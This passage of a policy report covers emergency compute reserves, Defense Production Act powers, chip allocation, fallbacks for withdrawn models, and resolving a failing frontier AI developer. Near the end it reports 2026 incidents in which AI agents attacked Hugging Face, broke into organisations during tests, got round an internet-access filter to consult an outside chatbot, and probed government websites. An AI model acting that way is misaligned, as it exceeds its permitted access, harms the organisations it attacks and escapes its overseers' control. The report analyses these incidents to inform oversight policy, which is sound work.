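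That peak is smaller than it sounds. It averages about 231,000 tokens a second. For the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model in the previous section, which needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, the total would be:

231,000 × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

About 230 chips could do the work if each ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Chips usually run less efficiently when answering requests, and demand is uneven, but even ten times as many would fit easily in one large data centre. If Maven was short of computing power, the shortage was probably of machines cleared for secret work. This supports the think tank's emphasis on certifying sites in advance more than it supports a very large reserve. A war with China, the case that worries Theodoropoulos most, could need far more chips.

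He models his plan on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which the Pentagon can call on commercial aircraft, as it did in August 2021. In exchange, participating airlines get priority for the Pentagon's peacetime business, according to Federal Times' *US has planes boats on call for emergencies why not satellites* (2023). That incentive weakens when the business shrinks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Crafting a New Structure* describes how the decline in freight to and from Afghanistan left far less money for such contracts.

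Cloud companies may want government business less than airlines do. Demand for AI computing still exceeds supply, according to eWeek's *SpaceX Could Challenge AWS, Microsoft and Google in Pentagon AI Deal*, so a company with spare chips can easily find another customer. The Army has offered land, which is scarcer than customers. Nieberg (2026), in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*, reports that it conditionally selected investment firms to build data centers on unused land at two bases, in Texas and Utah, in exchange for computing power.

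### Owning, reserving or seizing capacity

A government can own spare chips, pay a company for the right to use its chips in an emergency, or seize them when the emergency comes. Suppose it wants 10,000 chips on call and the market rent is $3 per chip per hour. Renting them all year and leaving them idle would cost:

10,000 × $3 × 8,760 hours = $263 million

An option might instead cost a tenth of that, $26 million a year, plus double rent of $6 an hour when the government used the chips. Each day of use would add $1.44 million, so a 30-day emergency would bring the year's bill to about $69 million. The option would be cheaper unless the government used the chips on more than 164 days a year.

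The prices are invented, but options should usually be cheaper for rare emergencies because somebody else uses the chips the rest of the time. But in an emergency the seller has to remove those paying customers at short notice, and it may break its promise to the government if the penalty would cost less than losing its largest client. The contract therefore needs a heavy penalty and occasional drills in which the company actually clears the machines. The government could also own a small number of chips for the first few hours and use options for the rest.

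Seizure requires no annual fee, but the Defense Production Act gives the federal government no general power to seize property. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953. Some state emergency laws let governors commandeer private property, though a governor who took over a data centre would still need its engineers to run it. The owner would also have a constitutional claim to compensation, so the government would still have to pay later.

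### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President powers that fall between an option and a seizure. Under Title I, he can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. He can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities among users. The company keeps its property and gets paid.

If the Department of Homeland Security needed 10,000 chips to keep hospital systems running, it could place a priority order with a cloud company. If the company had no spare chips, it would have to make other customers wait. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a company from damages when it breaks a contract to obey such an order. Without that protection, the cloud company might owe those customers more than the government was paying.

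The Act doesn't mention cloud computing, but the power probably covers it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes Title I as applying to materials and services. Dodge (2024) argues in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that AI chips qualify too. In 2003 Congress added the protection of critical infrastructure to the Act's definition of national defence, and that infrastructure includes computer systems whose loss would seriously damage public health or safety. Dodge wants the government to build a public cloud, so he has a reason to read the Act broadly, but the Biden administration also applied it broadly when it used Title I in 2022 to relieve a shortage of baby formula.

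According to Dodge and the Congressional Research Service, the President would have to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government has no other way to meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. The first finding is easy to argue for AI chips, but the second would be harder if the government could have signed option contracts beforehand and hadn't.

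Title III lets the government buy chips or pay companies to produce more. The fund for this can carry over only $750 million from year to year. Dodge calculated that the money then available would buy thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for a small reserve but not enough to replace a large developer's service. New chips would also arrive too late for most emergencies, whereas a priority order applies to machines already running.

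When a model is withdrawn, the Act is useful for moving chips to a replacement, but neither title can make the withdrawn model safe. If the Commerce Department has ordered a model offline, a priority order for the same model would only put two parts of the government in conflict.

The legal status of the Defense Production Act is unsettled. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. On 2 September, President Trump signed a stopgap law that extends various expiring authorities until 11 December, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The stopgap probably covers the Act, since Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump used its Title III powers for oil production on 22 October. If so, Title I is also in force, and both could lapse within weeks.

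A lapse in the Defense Production Act would be inconvenient but manageable. During the last one, in October and November 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, but existing ones continued, and Section 707, which never expires, remained in force. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's client note, adds that agencies could arguably still place new priority orders under existing umbrella contracts. A government that wanted emergency compute could therefore protect itself against a lapse by signing umbrella contracts with cloud companies while the Act is in force.

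A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the powers to 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. Under the bill, the President would probably have to declare a national emergency before redirecting chips after a failure at an AI company. Because he could make that declaration himself, the restriction would mainly force him to act in public.

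### Dividing 100,000 accelerators

The Defense Production Act gives the President power to decide who goes first, but no formula for deciding. Suppose a fire and a network failure leave a region with 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and three claimants want 170,000 between them:

- A developer wants 80,000 to continue training a model. It already has a reservation and would pay $9 per chip per hour.
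- A group of hospitals wants 30,000, of which 10,000 are for urgent care. It calls second and can afford $4.
- A team defending the electricity grid from hackers wants 60,000, of which 40,000 are urgent. It calls last and can pay $6.

| Rule | Developer | Hospitals | Grid defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Highest price | 80,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Public services first | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
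| Urgent uses first, then highest price | 50,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

First come, first served is simple and respects contracts, but it leaves the grid undefended because others called first. Selling to the highest bidder usually gets a scarce good to whoever values it most, but it fails here because the hospitals' bid reflects their budget, and most of the benefit goes to patients, who aren't bidding.

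Putting public services first protects the hospitals and the grid, but it also gives them 40,000 chips for work that could wait. The developer would pay $121 million to use those chips for two weeks (40,000 chips × 336 hours × $9 per chip-hour), while the hospitals and the grid defenders would together pay $67 million. The fourth rule covers every urgent need and leaves those chips with the developer, so it is better unless the public services' less urgent work is worth much more than they can pay.

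Giving urgent work priority is difficult because everyone will call their work urgent once the shortage begins. Officials should therefore agree the list of urgent work with hospitals and utilities beforehand, and check it against what those organisations actually run. They could also refuse priority to any organisation that hasn't arranged its own fallback, so that it doesn't get access ahead of those that prepared.

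The developer loses 30,000 chips under the fourth rule, but training is the easiest work to interrupt. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so they can stop and later resume from the last copy, while a doctor waiting for an answer can't pause in the same way. The government could buy options specifically on training capacity, paying developers a small monthly fee for the right to pause a run.

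The table is also based on the assumption that any chip can do any job. But someone would have to load the hospitals' model onto the developer's machines and confirm that the site is allowed to hold patient data. If that takes three days, the allocated chips won't help patients who need care on the first day.

### When the model itself is withdrawn

More chips don't help a user whose model is no longer available, as customers of Fable 5 found. The easiest remedy is to go back to an earlier version. This works if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault and the user has tested it on the same tasks. It fails if the developer has retired that version, so a hospital's contract should specify how long the developer will keep it running.

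A second supplier protects against a failure that affects only one company, but all of that company's customers will need a replacement at the same time. Suppose company A serves 40 per cent of the market, while B and C serve 30 per cent each and run at 80 per cent of capacity. B and C then each have room for another 7.5 per cent of the market, or 15 per cent in total, which is enough for fewer than four in ten of A's customers.

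If company A's model is shut down because it is dangerous, but its machines are sound, company B could use them. Whoever orders the shutdown should therefore arrange for A's cloud provider to lend the chips to A's rivals. A second supplier is less useful if it rents from the same failed cloud company or if the same jailbreak works on both companies' models.

Software suppliers have long used escrow, in which they deposit source code with a neutral firm that gives it to customers if the supplier fails. An AI developer could deposit a model's weights in the same way. To use them, customers would also need suitable machines, the software that runs the model, and engineers who understood both. Each deposit would create another copy that thieves could steal.

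The release conditions are the most important part of an escrow contract. Escrow makes sense if a developer goes bankrupt while its model is working safely. But if a government has stopped a model because it is dangerous, releasing the weights to hundreds of customers would defeat the order. The contract should therefore provide for release after insolvency but forbid it while a safety order is in force.

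The last possibility is a public fallback, an open-weight model that a government or a group of hospitals keeps ready on its own machines. It would probably be weaker than the best commercial models, but no developer could withdraw it. Nagar and Eaves (2025) estimate in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that the National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives US researchers access to computing, has the equivalent of about 5,000 H100 chips. By the same arithmetic as for Maven, 5,000 chips could produce about 430 billion tokens a day from a 200-billion-parameter model, or 43 billion at a tenth of that efficiency. That could support a lot of urgent work in hospitals and utilities, though not the whole economy, and would mean delaying the research that normally uses the chips.

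The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions. They must identify alternatives, test their plans and include in the contract a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. European supervisors can also inspect technology suppliers that they designate as critical.

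British regulators start from the service instead of the supplier. A bank must decide how long each important service, such as payments, could stop before the damage became intolerable, and show that it could recover within that time after a severe but plausible failure. A hospital could do the same, and might decide that it can go an hour without an AI system that flags urgent scans but a week without one that drafts letters. The first would need a tested replacement already running, while the second might need only a list of other suppliers.

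The transition period in the banking rules binds the supplier, but a supplier can't keep serving a bank if the government has ordered it to stop. A deadline like Anthropic's reported 90 minutes is far too short to choose, test and connect a new model. A hospital's plan therefore has to work with no notice. For the most urgent services, the plan has to include enough trained staff to do the work by hand until the replacement is ready.

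## Rescuing or closing a failing AI developer

A developer can run out of money while its models are still working well. Frontier developers order computing power years in advance, without knowing how many customers they will have, and they owe the payments even if the customers never come. If one couldn't pay, the government could leave it to the bankruptcy courts, guarantee its loans, take a stake, nationalise it, or close it in an orderly way that keeps its services going.

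### Fixed bills and uncertain revenue

By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half is due by the end of 2030 and that contracts without fixed amounts could add $150 billion to $175 billion. OpenAI has about $1.4 trillion of computing commitments over eight years, according to Mukunda's *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*.

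| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares |
| Computing commitments | $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045 | About $1.4 trillion over eight years |
| Value of the company, November 2026 | About $1.1 trillion at its listing price | $1.25 trillion, set by private investors |
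| Source of the quarterly figures | Share prospectus | Documents for investors, unaudited |

Quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited too, but investors can sue over errors in them, so Anthropic's numbers are the more reliable.

Anthropic is in no immediate danger of failing. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and must pay $70.7 billion of its commitments over the following year. Its stock-market listing on 19 November and a private share sale raised another $107.3 billion, though part of that went to existing shareholders. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic's own value had risen.

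The later years are harder to judge. If half the commitments fall due by the end of 2030, payments from October 2027 will average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and would have to grow by more than 70 per cent to cover those payments alone. That is quite possible, since revenue has just grown by 47 per cent in three months, but Anthropic would owe the same amount if growth stopped.

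OpenAI is more exposed. The loss in the table comes from documents seen by the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, and Interfax-Ukraine adds the cost of staff shares. Leaked audited accounts for 2025 showed an operating loss of about $21 billion on $13 billion of revenue. Investors have become more cautious. OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion in its latest funding round but cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The first $11 billion would cover one quarter's losses, though OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told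 investors a month earlier.

A commitment to buy computing differs from a debt because, if the developer breaks the contract, the supplier can rent the machines to someone else and claim only the difference. A rival that has won the developer's customers with a better product will probably want the machines. But if demand for AI falls everywhere, nobody will want them, and the supplier may lose almost the full value of the contract.

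### Who would lose money

An AI developer's sudden failure would affect its customers first. More than half of the Fortune 500 each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

Shareholders and suppliers have much larger sums at stake. The Japanese group SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for about 13 per cent of the company, according to the Arabic news site Arab 48. Oracle is building much of OpenAI's future capacity. When investors began to doubt that OpenAI could pay, Oracle's shares had their worst week since 2001, Mukunda writes.

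Lenders are harder to identify because much of the borrowing happens outside the developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. In the largest deal, a company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If the rent stops, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Broadcom then covers any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last, so they charge 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the protected debt.

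Suppose Anthropic drew the full $34.5 billion and then defaulted, and the machines sold for $15 billion. The protected lenders would receive that $15 billion and another $15 billion from Broadcom, while the unprotected lenders would lose everything. Broadcom's promise is a private backstop, and Google has made similar promises for some of the data centres. These promises would be hardest to keep in an industry-wide slump, when the machines would sell for the least and the guarantors' own sales would be falling.

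*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a note from the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks), describes the same kind of deal among the big cloud companies. It calls this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work like debt but mostly stay off the companies' balance sheets. The money comes from insurers and private credit funds, which lend directly to businesses. Banks provide credit lines to the borrowing vehicles, so they could suffer if a vehicle couldn't renew its loans.

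Private credit funds' exposure to AI was still modest in January. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) estimates that these funds had lent AI-related firms over $200 billion, about 8 per cent of all their loans, and that this could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The average fund had only about 5 per cent of its lending in AI. The paper considers the risks to financial stability moderate, but finds that GDP growth in the US and other countries slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended.

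They also noticed that funds charged AI firms almost the same interest margin as other borrowers (6.2 percentage points against 6.1), even though share prices implied extraordinary profits ahead. Either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the rewards. Gomes, a finance professor at the Wharton School, argues in *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026) that the US central bank needs much better data on who would bear the losses. Without it, officials facing a default might rescue a developer only because they couldn't tell what its failure would do.

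### The "backstop" remark

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. She said a guarantee would make loans cheaper and let the company borrow more against its chips. After a public outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman added that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

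Critics then pointed to a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House science office on 27 October. The company had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers that supply the industry, such as makers of electrical transformers. The letter shows that OpenAI wanted public money to lower the cost of what it was building, but it does not contradict Altman's denial, because guaranteeing a transformer factory's loan does not repay OpenAI's lenders.

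Whether such help counts as a bailout depends on the definition. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* follows the legal scholar Cheryl Block in distinguishing overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, from covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* claims that a bailout has already begun, and counts tax credits, public investments and government purchases of AI as part of it. But the institute defines a bailout as support to prevent a collapse, and most of these measures help growing companies expand. They would fit the definition better if the government enlarged them because a developer was about to fail.

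The administration's position also became less clear. Weeks after promising no federal bailout, David Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "We can’t afford to go backwards." He did not offer anyone money, but a lender could reasonably conclude that he might change his mind in a crisis.

### The case for letting a developer fail

In the Open Markets report, Matthew Scherer examines how governments have justified past bailouts. Officials usually argue that the company is too important to lose, and that it is basically sound or the victim of someone else's mistake. Scherer rejects both arguments for AI companies on the grounds that the industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, that its collapse would not spread as a bank's does, and that the companies chose to take the risk. He argues that other policies would address any wider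 harm better than payments to the companies would.

His case is convincing for a single developer that loses to its competitors. The chips, research and engineers all survive a bankruptcy, and rivals can hire the staff and serve the customers. Paying the old shareholders would add little. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, also warn of the political risk. After the 2008 election, Barack Obama's administration suffered from the belief that it had saved bankers and left everyone else to cope alone.

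Scherer is less consistent about an industry-wide crash. In *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it*, he and a co-author warn that the damage could be worse than in 2008, which is hard to reconcile with a low risk of contagion. The two views are compatible if the government helps households and sound lenders instead of AI companies, but officials would then have to know which lenders were sound. The report also relies on finances that have since changed. It argues that AI revenues would have to grow by orders of magnitude to pay the industry's debts. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times its revenue for the same period of 2025, although OpenAI's losses fit his argument better.

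Customers still need protection even if no one rescues the failed developer's owners. A hospital may need the developer's model for another month while it tests a replacement, and the bankruptcy courts have no duty to arrange continued access.

### Guaranteeing the loans

A loan guarantee makes most sense when Bagehot's rule applies, that is, when a sound developer can't renew a loan during a credit freeze. If the developer repays the loan, the public pays nothing.

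In ordinary times, the case for a public guarantee is weak because private companies already sell the same protection. Broadcom and Google guarantee Anthropic's deals because they profit from the chips, and they have good reason to examine the risk. Interest rates give a rough idea of what the guarantee is worth. Protected lenders accept a rate 2.75 percentage points lower than unprotected lenders do, a difference of $660 million a year on the $24 billion they lend. The guarantee itself is worth less than that, since part of the gap reflects the protected lenders' right to be repaid first.

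A public guarantee would save a borrower similar sums, but the government would bear the risk, even if no money left the Treasury at first. If the government guaranteed $30 billion and recovered only half after a default, it would lose $15 billion. With a 10 per cent chance of default, the expected cost would be $1.5 billion. Officials would need to recognise that cost when they signed, even before accounting for how the guarantee might change the developer's behaviour.

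### Taking a public stake

In July 2026, OpenAI was reported to have discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, and would be worth $62.5 billion at November's valuation of $1.25 trillion. Altman presented the offer as a way for Americans to share the gains from AI.

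The best argument for public ownership is that it gives the public a share of a company's gains, and this argument is stronger in a rescue. If taxpayers take the risk of saving a company, shares let them profit from its recovery, which a fixed-rate loan would not. But OpenAI was offering to donate a stake, and a donated stake brings in no cash, so it cannot save a developer that is running out of money. It would, however, give the government a reason to help later.

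Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, thinks this is the purpose of the offer. He cites George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry gradually gains control of the agency that regulates it. A government that decided which models OpenAI could release would also own part of the company. If it ordered a dangerous model offline and OpenAI's value fell by 20 per cent, a 5 per cent stake worth $62.5 billion would lose $12.5 billion.

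The federal government could easily absorb that loss, so the pressure would be mainly political. Mukunda recalls Solyndra, a solar company that failed after receiving a federal loan guarantee. Republicans used the failure against President Obama in the 2012 election, although the same office had backed Tesla. Once OpenAI is listed, anyone will be able to track the daily value of any government stake. An official considering a stop order shortly before an election would know that voters would see the price fall.

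The government already has an interest in AI companies' success, as it does across the whole economy, because it collects taxes and benefits from growth. A stake in one developer also gives officials a reason to favour it over its rivals. Holding non-voting shares in a fund that the regulators don't control would reduce this conflict but not remove it, since the same president could still appoint the regulators and be blamed for a loss.

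A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June would transfer half of the largest AI firms to the public through a one-time tax paid in shares. Because it covers all the largest firms, it would create less favouritism among them, but the loss in the example above would rise to $125 billion at OpenAI alone. Mukunda also expects foreign customers to treat a partly state-owned developer as an arm of the US government, and France is already replacing some American software.

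### Nationalising the company

Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that a company may be worthless to shareholders and still valuable to the public. Millions of people use the two companies' models, and their staff are among the best in the field. Both companies also began with promises to serve humanity, which public ownership might help them keep.

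The proposal would split each company in two. National laboratories, supervised by Congress, would develop the models. Public utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices, would run the computers. Executives and investors would get no special payout, and researchers would earn civil-service salaries. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, and that public researchers could save money by cooperating instead of training competing models.

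The plan would keep services running for users, whereas letting the company fail might interrupt them. It would also be expensive. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would lose about $44 billion a year, more than a fifth of the $200 billion that Congress spends annually on research and development. A public laboratory could reduce these losses by training fewer models, but it would fall behind any private rivals that kept training theirs.

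Civil-service pay is a more immediate difficulty. The paper accepts that dissatisfied researchers will leave. Some would be the people who know how to keep the weights secure or stop a misbehaving model, and the government would lose them just as it became responsible for both. It would also have to regulate a model it owned outright, which is a greater conflict of interest than holding a 5 per cent stake.

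Schneier and Sanders published the essay in August. Investors have since bought Anthropic's shares in the largest stock-market listing on record, so the essay's condition has not been met in Anthropic's case.

### What a resolution plan has to settle

In a resolution, a manager takes over the failed company, keeps its essential services running, and sells or closes the rest. US law does not require frontier developers to prepare for this, so the steps below would need a contract, a court order or a new statute.

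Whoever takes charge of a failing developer has to secure its model weights on the first day. The weights may be the company's most valuable asset, they can fit on a single server, and the staff with access to them may be about to lose their jobs. The plan should name a custodian, list every copy, including those at cloud companies, and require at least two people to approve any access. It should also specify what happens to models the company has never released, which may be more dangerous than the ones it sells.

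The manager must then keep the machines running. Bankruptcy law usually stops a supplier from ending a contract merely because its customer has filed for bankruptcy, but the supplier may have other ways to end it. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that either company can end with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Ninety days might be long enough to move customers elsewhere but too short to find a buyer. A plan could include paying suppliers ahead of other creditors if they promise longer notice.

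Keeping the service going may cost less than covering the company's losses. A hypothetical developer earns $3 billion a month and spends $2 billion on answering customers' requests, $2 billion on training new models and $0.5 billion on staff, so it loses $1.5 billion a month. If the manager stops all training, the loss becomes a surplus of $0.5 billion. If a quarter of the customers then leave and costs stay the same, the service runs a deficit of $0.25 billion a month, or $0.75 billion over three months. The manager would need to borrow that amount, which is a small fraction of what rescuing the whole company would cost.

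Safety and security staff need a reason to stay at a failing developer, because rivals would be trying to hire them and the company shares many of them hold would be worth nothing. Keeping 500 of them for six months would cost $500 million, if their pay averaged $1 million a year and each received a bonus equal to their pay for the six months. The developer could put the money into a trust, beyond the reach of its creditors, while it was still healthy.

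The plan must also limit who can buy the model. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can already review foreign purchases and recommend that the president block them. No agency has to check whether an American buyer can keep the weights secure. A sale to a rival may be quickest but leaves customers with fewer alternatives. Because weights can be copied, a manager trying to raise as much as possible for creditors could sell them several times. The plan should allow only one sale, let bidders test the model without receiving the weights, and require the seller to destroy its remaining copies.

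Finally, somebody has to bear the losses. In an ordinary bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid before other creditors, and shareholders are paid last. Suppose a sale raises $50 billion, of which $2 billion covers the cost of running the company until the sale and $18 billion repays the lenders with collateral. The remaining $30 billion goes to other creditors, who claim $100 billion and are mostly suppliers whose contracts the manager has cancelled. They receive 30 cents for each dollar they are owed, and the shareholders get nothing.

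People harmed by the developer's models would usually rank equally with its suppliers. If victims held $1 billion of the $100 billion in claims, they would receive $300 million. Paying them in full would reduce the other creditors' share only from 30 cents on the dollar to about 29.3 cents. A statute that put victims ahead of suppliers would cost each supplier very little in this case, but much more if a catastrophe made victims' claims large.

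All this assumes the model is safe to run. Bankruptcy protection does not generally prevent a government from enforcing safety laws, so a stop order would still apply. The manager would then have no revenue from that model and would mainly have to secure the weights, preserve the evidence and divide the remaining assets.

### Powers that exist only for banks

US bank regulators have experience with most of these steps. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) often takes over a failed bank on a Friday and reopens it on Monday under a new owner.

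| In a US bank failure | For a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| A regulator can close the bank before its money runs out | No equivalent: the company or its creditors must go to court |
| The FDIC can sell the bank over a weekend or run it as a temporary "bridge bank" | A bankruptcy court can approve a sale, usually after weeks or months |
| Banks pay into a fund that protects insured depositors | No fund for users |
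| The largest banks must write resolution plans in advance | No such duty |
| The largest banks must issue debt that can absorb their losses | No such duty |

After the 2008 crisis, Congress gave the FDIC a similar power over other large financial companies, but it would not cover an AI developer, which is not a financial company. Courts can occasionally move as fast as the FDIC. In September 2008, a judge approved the sale of Lehman Brothers' main US business to Barclays five days after Lehman filed for bankruptcy. But Barclays already knew the business and had been negotiating to buy it before the filing.

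The most important missing power, listed first in the table, is the power to step in before a developer files for bankruptcy. By then, the developer may have dismissed its security staff and fallen behind on its cloud bills. A law could let a manager step in when, for example, a developer's cash would cover less than six months of its committed payments. Anthropic's cash at the end of September would have covered about 22 months, even with no revenue. Nobody outside OpenAI can reliably do the same calculation for that company, so such a law would first have to make private developers report their cash and commitments.

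Even with all these powers, officials may protect more people than the law requires. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its shareholders lost their money, as intended. But regulators protected every depositor, including companies with far more than the insured limit of $250,000, because they feared runs on other banks. Officials closing a frontier developer could face demands from its suppliers and lenders for similar protection.

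In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University urges lawmakers to prepare legislation before a crash. Without waiting for Congress, developers could name a custodian for their model weights, fund a trust for security staff and negotiate longer notice periods with their cloud suppliers. Large customers could ask for proof of all three before signing contracts.

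## Choosing the institution that holds each power

No US statute names an official to stop a dangerous model, find replacement chips for a hospital or close a failed developer. The Commerce Department nevertheless stopped a model in June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responsible for stopping models, and a White House task force has taken on part of that job since October.

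### Six tests that conflict

An institution that holds an emergency power should be able to act quickly, understand the model, and have legal authority for its orders. It should also be independent of the developers and of day-to-day politics, answer for its decisions afterwards, and be able to reach machines in other countries. No institution does well on all six criteria, and improving on one often means doing worse on another.

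It is hard for an institution to be both technically expert and independent of the firms, because most people who understand frontier models work for a developer or used to. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal for CAISI to develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. She warns that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which here would be a developer.

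Speed conflicts with accountability, but letting officials act first and face review within days partly solves this. Independence from politics is harder to reconcile with accountability. A central bank can raise interest rates before an election because the president can't easily dismiss its governors. If a similarly protected agency kept shutting down safe models, voters would have no quick remedy.

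A power to punish also conflicts with technical knowledge, as developers' wariness of the EU's AI Office shows.

The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate for the power to stop a model.

| Candidate | Speed | Knowledge of models | Authority to stop one | Independence | Answers to | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes | Best | Full, over models it hosts | None from its own interests | Its board, and courts if someone sues | Its own servers anywhere |
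| White House | Hours | Borrowed from agencies | Only through agencies | Least from politics | Voters, Congress | That of its agencies |
| DHS and its cyber agency | Hours to days | Limited | Proposed | Under the president | President, Congress, courts | US companies |
| Commerce's export-control bureau with CAISI | Hours | Good, with few staff | Disputed | Under the president, close to firms | President, Congress, courts to a limited degree | US companies and users of US chips abroad |
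| Independent agency or council | Days to months | It would have to hire | None without a new law | Good, if presidents respect it | Congress, courts | US companies |
| Courts | A day to years | Little | Only in a case that someone brings | Strong | Higher courts | Companies within their jurisdiction |
| EU AI Office | Probably weeks | Growing | In statute | Strong from US politics | European courts and Parliament | The EU market |
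| International body | Months or longer | Borrowed from national institutes | None | Depends on its members | Member states | Potentially global |

### The developer, and what the pauses of 2026 showed

Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if the industry works with the government and others. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, thinks Big Tech cannot regulate itself (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves last summer partly support both views.

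OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations after its models broke into three organisations during tests. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

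On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then announced that it was pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all runs that gave them access to tools. Later that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

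These decisions delayed both companies in a close race, and no published order required them. They are evidence that developers sometimes put safety before sales.

The timing of detection and disclosure is less reassuring. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI could have stopped the agents within minutes, but it didn't work out that they were probably its own until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Anthropic announced its three breaches on 30 July, although the faulty tests dated back to April.

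Outsiders also had to rely on the companies to say what had stopped and why. Press accounts of the September pause differ on what led to it. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that consulted a chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

The August pauses affected training and testing, not products that customers were already paying for. Withdrawing a product is a harder decision, and officials say Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5. Developers can stop a model faster than anyone else, so they should have the first duty to do it, but they should also have to report within hours to someone who can overrule them.

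### The White House Accord

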